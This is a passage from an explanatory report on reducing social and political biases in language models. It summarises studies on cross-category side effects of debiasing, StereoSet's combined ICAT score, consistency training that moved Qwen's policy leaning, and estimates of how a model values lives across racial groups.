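|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual sentences with added context | About 1 billion parameters | Gender bias and language ability |
| Harm filters | None | Mentions of men and women removed |
| Filtering Russian propaganda | 30 billion | No political or social leaning |
| Syntactic Smoothing | A small model with 8 layers | Preference for common words |
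| Consistency training | 14 billion | Treatment of American political topics |
| Techniques from psychology | 70 billion | Social stereotypes and reasoning |

Chand and colleagues tested whether reducing one leaning affects others. They applied four methods to ten models, each time targeting one kind of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession), and measured all four kinds with StereoSet. Two methods subtracted a direction from the hidden state, one at a single layer and the other at five. The third was an instruction to the model to avoid the bias, and the fourth, BiasEdit, changed some of the model's weights.

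Their main score combines stereotypes with language ability:

$$\mathrm{ICAT}=\mathrm{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\,100-\mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

SS is the usual StereoSet score, and LMS is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a relevant sentence to an unrelated one. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has a combined score of 72. If a method lowers SS to 55 but also lowers LMS to 78, the combined score falls to 70.2, so the model counts as worse overall even though it is less stereotyped.

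The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while scores for other kinds of stereotype became significantly worse in 31.5%. For example, methods aimed at race lowered the average race score by 1.70 points and the average profession score by 3.20. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype most often, in 72.5% of runs, but it was trained on StereoSet's own examples, and its effects varied widely between models. The researchers suggest that models learn race, religion, gender and profession as overlapping concepts because writers discuss them together. Religion scores changed most as a side effect, but they are also the noisiest because they are based on only 78 items.

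Raj and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their method used only gender examples for training, but it also reduced bias in other categories by up to 14.8%. The results may differ because subtracting a direction can damage whatever else the model stores along it, whereas a procedure for questioning a stereotype applies to any group. The two studies also used different tests and scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

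Consistency training also shifted Qwen's broader policy preferences toward the center, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale based on American politicians' policy preferences, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Qwen remained on the left, so a model can treat two sides more equally and still prefer one.

Phan and colleagues also had the model choose between outcomes that affect different numbers of people, and used its choices to estimate the value it assigned to lives in each group. The values for other racial groups differed from the value for white people by a typical factor of 38 before training and about 3.3 afterwards. This is a large change for training that included no mention of such choices, but forced choices may not predict how the model would advise or describe a real person.
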